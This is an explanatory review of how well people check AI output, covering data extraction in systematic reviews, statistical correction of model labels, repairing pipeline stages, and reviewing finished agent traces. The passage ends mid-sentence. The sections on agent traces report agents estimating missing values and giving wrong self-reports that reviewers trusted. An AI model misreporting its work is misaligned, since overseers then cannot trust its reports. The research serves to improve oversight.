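The largest test of human-checked AI extraction took place within six ongoing systematic reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting 9,341 values from 63 studies. In one, a version of Claude extracted the values and a person verified them. In the other, people did all the work. The AI-assisted values were 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for the human ones, and the AI-assisted method cut the median time per study from 125 minutes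 to 84.

The trial shows that a model and a checker can replace a fully human process, but it cannot show how much accuracy the checker added, because nobody scored the model's output before the check. It may also overstate the accuracy of both methods. Adjudicators went back to the publications only where the two methods disagreed, so a mistake that both made could be counted as correct. The trial also used old models, Claude 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet.

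Missing data accounted for 5.5 of the 9.0 percentage points of error left in the AI-assisted values after the check. This makes sense, because a checker can compare an extracted number with a page in seconds but has to search the whole publication to find out that a number is missing. Invented data made up another 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 in the human process, so the checker missed some of the model's inventions. Only 2.5% of the AI-assisted values had major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion. A check that corrects every kind of error equally will therefore improve a review's table more than its conclusions.

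A checker can use the type of field, as well as disagreement, to decide what to check. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that 25% of extracted costs were wrong, compared with 9% of patient characteristics. But 18% of patient characteristics were missing. In that case, a checker should compare the cost figures with the source and search the text for missing patient characteristics.

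Checking also takes much longer than extraction. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the model took 4.5 minutes per article alone and 64.5 minutes with human verification, while people working without the model took about 240. Before the check, 98.2% of the values it extracted were correct, and it had found 96.6% of those it should have. So a person spent an hour on each article looking for errors in a few per cent of the data. That may be worthwhile for a treatment guideline, but it is hard to justify for a quick literature survey.

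Two planned trials should give better numbers. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised comparison between a model paired with a human checker and two human extractors. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a plan to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials. For 25 of them, the study will also examine the errors the model made before the human check, which Gartlehner's trial did not measure.

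### How accurate labels lead to a false conclusion

When a statistic is computed from labels, the share of correct labels is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is right. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 patient comments from each of two hospitals, and 30% of the comments from each are complaints. A model never labels a harmless comment as a complaint, but it misses 5% of the complaints from the first hospital and 25% of those from the second, where patients write longer comments. It therefore labels 28.5% of the first hospital's comments as complaints and 22.5% of the second's. Its labels are 95.5% accurate, yet a standard test finds a significant difference between the hospitals, with a p-value of about 0.002, even though their true complaint rates are equal. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the hospitals were really the same. Adding more comments would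 lower the p-value further without removing the false difference.

Errors do less damage when they are spread evenly. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 hospital records to see whether a new antibiotic caused more bad reactions than an older drug. They set the true effect to a coefficient of 1.0 in a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) and had three simulated annotators label the records.

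| The annotator's errors | Accuracy of labels | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more reactions to the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more reactions to the older drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels gave the estimate closest to the truth. Random errors shrink the estimated difference between the groups towards zero, while errors that depend on the group can move it in either direction. Labels from two annotators with almost the same accuracy would have led a drug company to make opposite mistakes about its product.

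Real data show a milder version of this. Yang and Wang had eight models grade essays from a trial of a reading programme in American primary schools. The human grades gave an effect of 0.44. The models' grades all gave positive but smaller effects, from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose grades correlated best with the human ones (0.73) gave a fairly low estimate, and the highest estimate came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

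### Thirty-seven labelling tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. They had 18 models label the texts, using several prompts for each task. For every hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model labels, and counted the conclusion from the model labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion from the human labels in significance or direction.

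The best models reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

GPT-4o, the best model tested, found a difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, it missed the difference 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. Its average error rate across the two kinds of case was 31%. Random labels would have an error rate of 53%, so the best models did much better than chance but were still far from reliable.

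High labelling accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. One task had an F1 score of 93% (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels) but still produced wrong conclusions half the time. Another had an F1 score of 96% and a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. Conclusions were least reliable near the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, where error rates approached 70%. Even when GPT-4o's conclusion was correct, its estimate of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

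Some of these disagreements would also occur between two sets of human labels, especially for borderline results, so not all of them are model errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones probably make fewer errors. But the hospital example shows that 95.5% accuracy can still produce a false difference, and most studies lack the full set of human labels that would reveal it.

The researchers then had people label a random sample of the texts. The simplest approach, replacing the model's label on each checked text, left false positives at 30% to 38%. Ignoring the model and using only 100 human labels cut them to about 10%. Replacement did worse because 100 corrections in a set of 10,000 change at most 1% of the labels, which leaves the model's bias almost intact.

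With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%. On average, this beat every method that included the model's labels.

### Correcting a total from a small sample

A researcher can make much better use of the same checks by treating them as a measurement of the model's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, the calculation is

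corrected average = average model label on all texts + average of (human label − model label) on the checked texts

Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts and marks 3,000 of them, or 30%, as complaints. A researcher picks 200 of the texts at random and has a person label them. The model had marked 60 of these as complaints, but the person marks only 52. The model wrongly marked 14 texts as complaints and missed six real ones, for a total of 20 errors. The average difference between the human and model labels is (52 − 60) / 200, or −4 percentage points. Adding this to 30% gives a corrected estimate of 26%.

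If the researcher had only replaced the 200 labels and recalculated, the estimate would have moved from 30% to 29.92%. The correction uses the same sample but moves the estimate further because it applies the sample's average error to all 10,000 texts.

The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the model is. Its precision depends on how often the model is wrong and how many texts the person checks. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give the variance when the checked texts are part of the full set:

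variance = (1/N) × [Var(Y) + E((Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))]

Y is the human label and f is the model's label, each 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. N is the number of texts, π is the chance that a person checks a given text, and E means the average over texts. Here π is 200/10,000, or 0.02, so 1/π − 1 is 49. Var(Y) is 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. The model is wrong on 10% of texts, so the other term is 0.10 × 49, or 4.9. Dividing the sum of the two terms by 10,000 gives a variance of about 0.0005, and the 95% confidence interval is 26% plus or minus 4.4 percentage points.

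Angelopoulos and colleagues give a slightly different formula for a checked sample that is separate from the large set:

variance = Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N

where n is the number of checked texts. The result is almost the same. In both formulas, the errors on the small sample contribute most of the uncertainty, and the 10,000 model labels contribute very little.

The model's labels still help. The 200 human labels alone would give an interval of plus or minus 6.1 points, and it would take about 380 of them to match the combined estimate. The benefit depends on the model:

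| Share of texts the model gets wrong | 95% interval with 200 checks | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | ±2.9 points | 890 |
| 10% | ±4.4 points | 380 |
| 20% | ±6.2 points | 190 |

At 20%, the researcher would do slightly better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this problem by adding a weight, λ, that sets how far the estimate relies on the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) writes the estimate as

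λ × average model label on unchecked texts + average of (human label − λ × model label) on checked texts

The parameter λ sets how much the model counts, from fully at 1 to not at all at 0, where only the human labels count. The method chooses λ from the data, and a suitable choice makes the variance no larger than with human labels alone.

The same approach works for medians and regressions. To compare two groups, the researcher can correct each group separately. In the hospital example, this would on average add 1.5 points to the first hospital and 7.5 to the second, bringing both back to 30%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages that make such corrections, including two for the programming language R.

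### The items stay wrong

The correction leaves the individual labels unchanged, so about 980 of the other 9,800 texts are still mislabeled. The total is right on average because the researcher knows the net effect of the errors, even without knowing which texts are mislabeled.

The investment firm could use this method to estimate what share of companies blame rising costs for lower profits. It would not help an analyst decide about one company, because the correction does not show whether the model misread that company's filing, so someone has to check the filing itself. A firm that wants to do both needs a random sample to estimate the totals and a targeted search to find individual errors.

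The results of a targeted search should not be treated as a random sample. In *EviSearch*, 27% of the values in the review queue were wrong, compared with about 10% across the table. A researcher who treated the queue as typical would badly overestimate the error rate. The human labels must also be sound, because any bias in them will bias the correction. Reviewers should probably not see the model's label, since they might tend to agree with it and make the correction too small.

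### Choosing which labels to check

It is possible to concentrate checks on doubtful items and still get a sound total, provided that every item the model might have got wrong has a known chance of being checked. This is the idea of active statistical inference. Zrnic and Candès start from the model's uncertainty about each item. For a yes-or-no label, they measure it as

u = 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to "yes". A text at 60% scores 0.8 and one at 99% scores 0.02. Each text's chance of being checked is set in proportion to this score, and scaled so that the expected number of checks fits the budget.

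To keep the total unbiased, the method divides each difference between the human and model labels by the text's chance of being checked:

estimate = average over all texts of [f + (Y − f) × ξ / π]

Here ξ is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 if not. An error found in a text with a 5% chance of being checked counts 20 times, and one found in a text with a 1% chance counts 100 times. If every text has the same chance of being checked, the formula is the same as the original correction.

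Suppose the model is uncertain about 2,000 of the 10,000 texts and gets 40% of them wrong, but gets only 2.5% of the other 8,000 wrong, so its overall error rate is still 10%. If uncertain texts are four times as likely to be checked as the others, the 200 checks split evenly between the two groups, and the interval narrows from plus or minus 4.4 points to 3.6. The person still checks only 200 texts, but the estimate is now as precise as one from about 585 human labels. In some of Zrnic and Candès's experiments, active sampling needed over 80% fewer labels than a conventional analysis.

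Checking can also focus too heavily on uncertain texts. If the chance of checking a text were strictly proportional to its group's error rate, uncertain texts would be 16 times as likely to be checked as confident ones. Only about 40 of the 200 checks would then fall on the confident group, and a single error found there would count for 200 texts. The interval would go back to 4.4 points, no better than with random sampling. If the model is confidently wrong more often than its scores suggest, the result is worse than with random sampling.

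*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) confirms that poor uncertainty scores can lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this with a method that learns how strongly to follow the scores to minimize the estimate's variance. The probabilities are also useful in the analysis. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that a regression's precision after human correction can depend on whether the researcher keeps the model's full probabilities or only its top label.

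### Why corrections miss real effects

Even if these methods are unbiased, Baumann and colleagues did not find them better overall. They tested two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference, one with active sampling. Both cut false positives sharply, and the one with active sampling brought them down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels.

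In the example of 10,000 texts, the researcher would report 30% plus or minus 0.9 points without a correction. This interval is narrow because its calculation assumes all 10,000 labels are correct, and it excludes the better estimate of 26%. The corrected interval is almost five times as wide because it includes the uncertainty about the model's errors. A test based on the corrected interval will raise fewer false alarms but miss more small differences.

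Two groups of 10,000 texts might really differ by five points, with the model wrong on 10% of texts in each. If a person checks 200 texts per group, the corrected difference has a margin of error of 6.3 points, and the researcher would detect the gap only about a third of the time. With 1,000 checks per group, the margin falls to 2.9 points and the researcher would detect the gap more than 90% of the time. The uncorrected comparison has a margin of 1.3 points. With it, the researcher would easily detect this gap if the model made the same errors in both groups, but would also detect the false gap between the two hospitals, and couldn't tell which gap was real without human labels.

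It is less clear why human labels alone did better than the corrections, since accurate model labels should add some information. Part of the reason is probably that many collections were small. More than half of the 37 tasks had fewer than 2,500 texts, so a sample of 1,000 covered a large share of the data and model labels for the rest had little to add. The overall risk also weights missed and false effects equally. A researcher about to announce a discovery would reasonably accept more missed effects for fewer false ones, while someone screening texts for leads might prefer the opposite. Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or a corrected estimate in the first situation, and the uncorrected mixture when missed effects are the greater worry.

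## What happens when people correct one stage and leave the rest alone?

The most direct way to compare stages is to have people correct one stage's output, run the rest of the system on the corrected version, and measure how much the final results improve. Few researchers have done this, probably because they have to pay people both to make the corrections and to judge the results.

### Three repairs to a captioning system

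*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) reports what happened when people corrected one stage of a system that wrote captions for photographs. The system had three parts. A detector listed and scored words that seemed to fit the photograph, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000. A sentence generator, a simple statistical language model, turned those words into 500 candidate captions without access to the photograph. A ranker compared the candidates with the photograph and chose one.

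Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, rated the captions for 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. Workers then repaired each part's output separately. For the detector, they added missing objects and activities to the word list and removed wrong ones. For the sentence generator, they removed captions that were badly written or made no sense. For the ranker, they saw each photograph with its ten highest-ranked captions and chose up to three that fitted best, and the caption with the most votes won. After each repair, the remaining parts ran as usual and workers rated the new captions.

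| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Points gained | Cost of repair | Points per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | $450 | 2.3 |
| Sentence generator | 59.3% | 1.5 | $900 | 0.2 |
| Ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | $250 | 6.3 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | $1,600 | 1.8 |

The costs are upper limits and leave out the $250 for rating the captions.

Correcting the ranker helped most, although the system's designers had expected that of the detector. This was partly because the ranker came last, so every correction reached the user. People correcting it could also work around mistakes from earlier stages. In one case the detector listed "blender" with a low score for a photograph that contained no blender, the sentence generator used the word anyway, and the ranker picked that sentence. A person choosing among ten captions can pick another one without working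 out which stage was at fault. Choosing a caption is also quick, which kept the cost down.

The comparison favoured the ranker in one respect, because workers who picked the best caption made much the same judgment as workers who rated the result. But the three repairs came in the same order on an automatic score that compares each caption with five written by people, so shared taste is unlikely to fully explain that order.

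Repairing the ranker could help only if the list contained a good caption. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers said that none of the ten captions fitted, which limited this repair to about 80.8%. Repairing all three parts took the system past that limit, to 86.9%, because correcting the word lists and removing bad sentences gave workers better captions to choose from. After the ranker repair, the other two added 13.3 points for $1,350, or about one point per $100. The ranker was therefore the best use of a $250 budget, but a developer who needed more than 80% also had to pay for repairs to the earlier parts.

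The workers who repaired the sentence generator did not see the photograph, because the generator didn't have it either. They could reject a caption about a cat playing a video game, but not a fluent caption about the wrong animal. Their repairs removed a quarter of the captions the system had originally chosen, but satisfactory captions rose by only 1.5 points because most captions with language mistakes had other faults too. The $900 bought a reusable list of bad phrases, which removed 16.1% of the chosen captions across a collection of 40,504 photographs, so the cost per photograph would fall with use.

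### Good corrections that made captions worse

Correcting only the objects in the detector's word lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%. Correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%. Differences of about a point could be chance, but individual photographs show how an accurate correction can make a caption worse.

For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed the word "computer", which the detector had wrongly listed. The sentence generator had learned from ordinary captions and gave a very low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it produced a caption about a person, which was worse than the original. Corrected activities led to captions such as "A woman holding an office". Other corrections had no effect. The system could not produce a good caption for a photograph of a guitar because its vocabulary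 did not include the word "guitar".

Nushi and colleagues use the term non-monotonic error for cases where improving one part of a system makes the whole system worse. This can happen when developers have tuned a later part to make up for the faults of an earlier one. The formula for added accuracy doesn't account for this, because it assumes that fixing the only error in a task makes the result correct. When later stages can undo or misuse a correction, the formula overstates how much accuracy early review adds.

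The captioning system dates from 2015, and its percentages don't apply to current models, which can caption a photograph in a single step. The method still works for any system with stages whose output a person can read and correct. The investment firm could take 100 past reports, have someone correct the extracted figures, rerun the later stages and count how many more reports come out right. It could then restore the original figures and do the same for the calculations.

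### Editing the plan or supervising the execution

Three to five workers voted on each repair to the captioning system, so the results are close to the best people could have done. Most real reviewers work alone. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an AI agent to help with six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan with numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action.

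The researchers divided people into four groups. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Another supervised the plan's execution and could approve, comment on or replace each action, but could not edit the plan. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
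|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Perfect | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Perfect | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Perfect | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so on average it seemed to make little difference. Neither kind of involvement had a consistent significant effect.

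In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, so the agent made the purchase and never got to the sale. Splitting the step fixed the problem, but few of the people who could edit the plan did so successfully. People who only supervised the execution had a repair rate of zero because the system gave them no way to add the missing action, even if they noticed it.

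In the alarm task, the plan was already perfect, and the agent usually carried it out correctly. When people could edit the plan but not supervise the execution, accuracy fell from 95% to 75%. Editing also lowered the average quality of the flight and trip plans. People used the delete button 394 times across all tasks, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. This may explain some of the damage, because deleting a step also removed all the details listed under it.

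Supervising the execution clearly helped on only one task, the trip. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Accuracy rose from 6% to 23% when people could step in, though more than three-quarters still ended up with the wrong trip.

People had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans to produce a correct result. The plans were tidy and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

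Whether editing helps therefore depends on how often the agent's plans are flawed. Editing alone turned 10 failures in 100 into successes in the currency task, but turned 20 successes in 100 into failures in the alarm task. If those rates were typical, letting people edit every plan would raise accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the plans were flawed. The real threshold could be quite different, since these two tasks are the extremes of the experiment, but better models produce a smaller share of flawed plans.

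A correct plan also did not guarantee a correct result. He et al. found that 235 of the 717 runs with top-quality plans, about a third, still failed. In nearly all of those, the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Runs with plans in the lowest two of five quality grades succeeded only 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for the middle two grades and about 67% for the top grade. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between grades, but it suggests that reviewers should look for flaws that would make the plan fail, such as two transactions in one step, and leave smaller ones alone.

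The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model from 2023. A current agent would probably make both currency transactions without help and produce far fewer invalid actions, so the success rates are out of date. The harm from editing correct work may persist, since a better agent produces more correct work that people could spoil. People who took part in the planning or the execution also found the tasks more demanding and felt less confident about the stage they had worked on, even where accuracy did not change.

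### Repairing part of a plan

A newer experiment gave people more ways to change a plan. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people at a research lab were asked to repair an agent's plans for answering questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. Each plan was a diagram of subtasks, with arrows showing which results each subtask used. For half the questions, people could edit the diagram by hand or ask a model to rewrite the whole plan. For the other half, they could also select part of the plan and have the model revise, merge or split just that part.

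The extra tools made the work feel easier but did not make the answers better. People got 37 of 52 answers right (71%) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63%) with the extra ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. The experiment had no group that left the plans alone, so it can't show how much accuracy the repairs added.

The study again shows that a good plan can still lead to a wrong answer. The researchers gave each finished plan one point for each of three essential steps, and the 52 plans made with the basic tools averaged 2.9, so at most five of them lacked a step. Since 15 of the answers were wrong, at least ten wrong answers came from plans that had every essential step. People could check the result of each subtask, and early in a session they did, but as they tired they accepted answers that looked plausible.

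In a separate test without people, the researchers took plans known to solve school mathematics problems and damaged one part of each. They then gave GPT-4o an instruction for undoing the damage, along with either the whole plan or only the damaged part to rewrite.

| Repair needed | Correct answers after rewriting the whole plan | Correct answers after rewriting only the broken part |
|---|---|---|
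| Reword a step | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Assign a step to another agent | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% |

Local repair worked well when one step had the wrong wording, but failed when the repair affected how the steps fitted together. This is probably because the steps around a new step also have to change to use it. Letting the model read the whole plan while it rewrote only the broken part raised the average to 65.7%, so some of the failures came from missing context. Letting it change the repaired part's inputs and outputs without seeing the rest of the plan cut the average to 18.7%.

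The same problem arises when a reviewer corrects one figure in a report. A system that reruns every later stage will more reliably update whatever depends on that figure than a person who edits the text in one place.

### Which flaws people notice in a plan

Some flaws are very hard to see in a plan or draft. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to improve a flawed data analysis plan and critique a flawed analysis, both without help from AI. More than half noticed most of the mistakes visible in the text. For example, 70% objected to leaving out employees who did not use the software the analysis was about.

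Almost nobody noticed mistakes that required checking a claim against the evidence. In one case, the analysis found correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, but the text beside them explained what a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20 people caught this. The researchers did not carry out the edited plans, so nobody knows how much the corrections would have improved the analysis.

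Working closely on an early stage also takes time from the later ones. In another part of the study, the same people had 30 minutes to work with an agent on a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. Five of them explored the data and broke the task into parts before building anything. Their work scored 65% for validity but 18% for completeness, though they might have finished with a few more hours. The nine who pasted the whole assignment into the agent scored 51% for validity and 82% for completeness. The groups were small and people chose their own approach. Four of the five who explored first were experts, compared with three of the nine who pasted, so the difference in validity may reflect expertise more than method.

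### Changing a stage's instructions

Each correction so far fixed one caption or one plan, but a correction to a stage's instructions applies to everything the stage produces afterwards. In *EviSearch*, for example, the revised field definitions applied to the tables of clinical trials produced after the revision.

*PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) describes a tool that helps developers at Sony correct one stage of a pipeline without changing the others. The developer runs the pipeline on test cases with known final answers. Developers seldom have correct answers for the stages in between, so a model works backwards from the final answer and drafts what each stage should have produced. A model then compares each stage's real output with the draft, marks it as a pass, a warning or a failure, and suggests new instructions. The developer reads the output, decides which stage to change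 and edits the suggestion. The tool then reruns the whole pipeline to show how the change affects the final results.

Developers used it on a five-stage pipeline that checks documents against dozens of rules, and the share of correct judgments the pipeline made on several dozen documents rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. Many of the changes they accepted made a stage write out its results more explicitly or tightened the criteria for a single stage. In a six-stage pipeline that recommends items to users, the share of cases with a suitable item among the top five rose from 30% to 38%.

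These gains are large but difficult to credit to any one stage, because the developers revised the pipelines over several rounds and the paper gives only the totals. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of documents for the final measurement, so some of the improvement may come from instructions that happen to suit the test documents. No comparison group revised the same pipelines without the tool.

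Kawamura and colleagues also let a model revise five pipelines on its own, starting from deliberately minimal instructions. The best score in three rounds beat the unrevised pipeline in four of the five cases, and on a scheduling task it rose from 0.19 to 0.80. The score on word problems stayed at zero because the scoring gave almost no credit for a wrong answer, even when the earlier steps were good, so the model could not identify which revisions were helping. In this automatic mode, the tool keeps a revision only if repeated runs show an improvement. A similar rule would have rejected the activity corrections in the captioning system, which improved the word lists but not the captions.

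The best place for a new instruction may be the stage after the one that loses information. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measured how much accuracy pipelines lose when one stage hands its work to the next, and found losses of up to 40.5 points with the same model and the same stages. On one set of mathematics problems, adding filler text to the handoff recovered no accuracy, which suggests that the missing piece was the original problem. The paper recommends giving the problem again to the stage that follows the faulty handoff. If a stage has to list the quantities in a problem, its instructions should also tell it to keep the relationships between them. The loss ranged from 4.5 to 36.5 points depending on how one stage's instructions were worded. The investment firm could make an equivalent repair by giving the model that writes the report the analyst's question and the filing, along with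 the computed changes.

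## Can people find the error when they review a finished run?

Correcting a plan or a single stage requires attention while the agent works, but many users would rather hand over the task, do something else, and check the result when they come back. They then have an answer, usually a short summary of how the agent reached it, and a trace that can run to hundreds of actions, notes and screenshots.

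*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people reviewing finished runs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and runs code. The system shows users the agent's plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

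### Small errors in a long trace

In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, one of nine pizza orders ended up wrong, as did five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

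In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment. In most of the faulty recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

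Errors like these are hard to see in a trace because it records what the agent did, and the errors came from a page it didn't read or a question it didn't ask. Many participants also looked at the final result first and opened the trace only if something seemed unlikely, which a guessed ticket price rarely does. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

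### Three summaries of the same kind of run

The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements for a correct answer. The list had a tick beside each requirement the agent had met and was followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. With each display, people reviewed two wrong finished runs and one right one, and they could always open the full trace.

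| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the list of requirements and assumptions, the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find. But each display came with its own three questions, so some of the difference may be because the list's questions were easier. People also spent longer with the list and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart. The extra reading may have helped as much as the list did.

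For the third study, the researchers built the list into the trace, so clicking a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged eight finished runs, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per run. They used the ordinary trace for four runs and the new interface for the other four.

People judged 35 of 48 runs correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The difference came from the right answers, of which people rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

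It did seem to save time. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271, though with so few cases that could be chance. The change in confidence is more worrying:

| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| When accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| When accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary trace, people who missed an error tended to feel unsure, so a firm could have sent those doubtful approvals to a second reviewer and probably found some of the errors. With the new interface, people were as confident about the errors they missed as about the answers they rightly accepted.

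The green ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement. Lists generated automatically from the trace alone would have the same weakness.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

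In the second study, the most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." People caught errors least often with the flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

A reviewer who asks whether the steps look sensible is checking the plan. "Open the filing, find revenue, compute the change" is a sensible plan even if the agent then reads last year's column instead of this year's. Suppose, for illustration, that the process looks sensible for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A reviewer who was 50% confident in an answer should be only about 51% confident after seeing a sensible process. People seem to treat a sensible process as much stronger evidence.

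*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how explanations affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers caught | False alarms on right answers |
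|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| The model's full reasoning | 46% | 25% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 42% | 26% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their own averages are less negative. Seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers and did not change how often they caught wrong ones. The new interface for Magentic-UI had much the same effect. The one-sided argument did do harm, and the arguments on both sides gave the best catch rate, but differences of a few points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

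Participants who saw the full reasoning judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%) than when they did not (67%), and they accepted more answers (87% compared with 36%). Participants who saw arguments on both sides judged more answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful (64%) than when they did not (51%). *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model and trusted it more detected fewer errors in its reasoning, and that they seldom noticed when a step was missing. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), source passages and model-written explanations both helped people check answers faster, but people detected fewer of the model's errors when they had the explanations.

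The layout people prefer can also be a poor one for finding errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people short solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, some with a planted error. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out. People located 57% of the errors in it and wrongly flagged 19% of the correct solutions. With plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 8% of the correct solutions. Another structured format, which split the solution into a series of smaller problems, let people locate 90.5% of the errors, but they wrongly flagged 21% of the correct solutions. These percentages are rough because each person saw each format only once in this part of the study. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, which may be why people found a much larger share of the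 errors than they do in an agent's trace.

### A diagram that did help

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a system that turns the record of a finished run into a diagram of connected steps. A reviewer can open any step to see its input and output, and can rerun it. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed recorded runs, some with the diagram and some with only the request, a progress checklist and the output.

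The chart improved people's understanding of the run. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with it and 78% without it, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%. They also recognised more often that the task had gone wrong:

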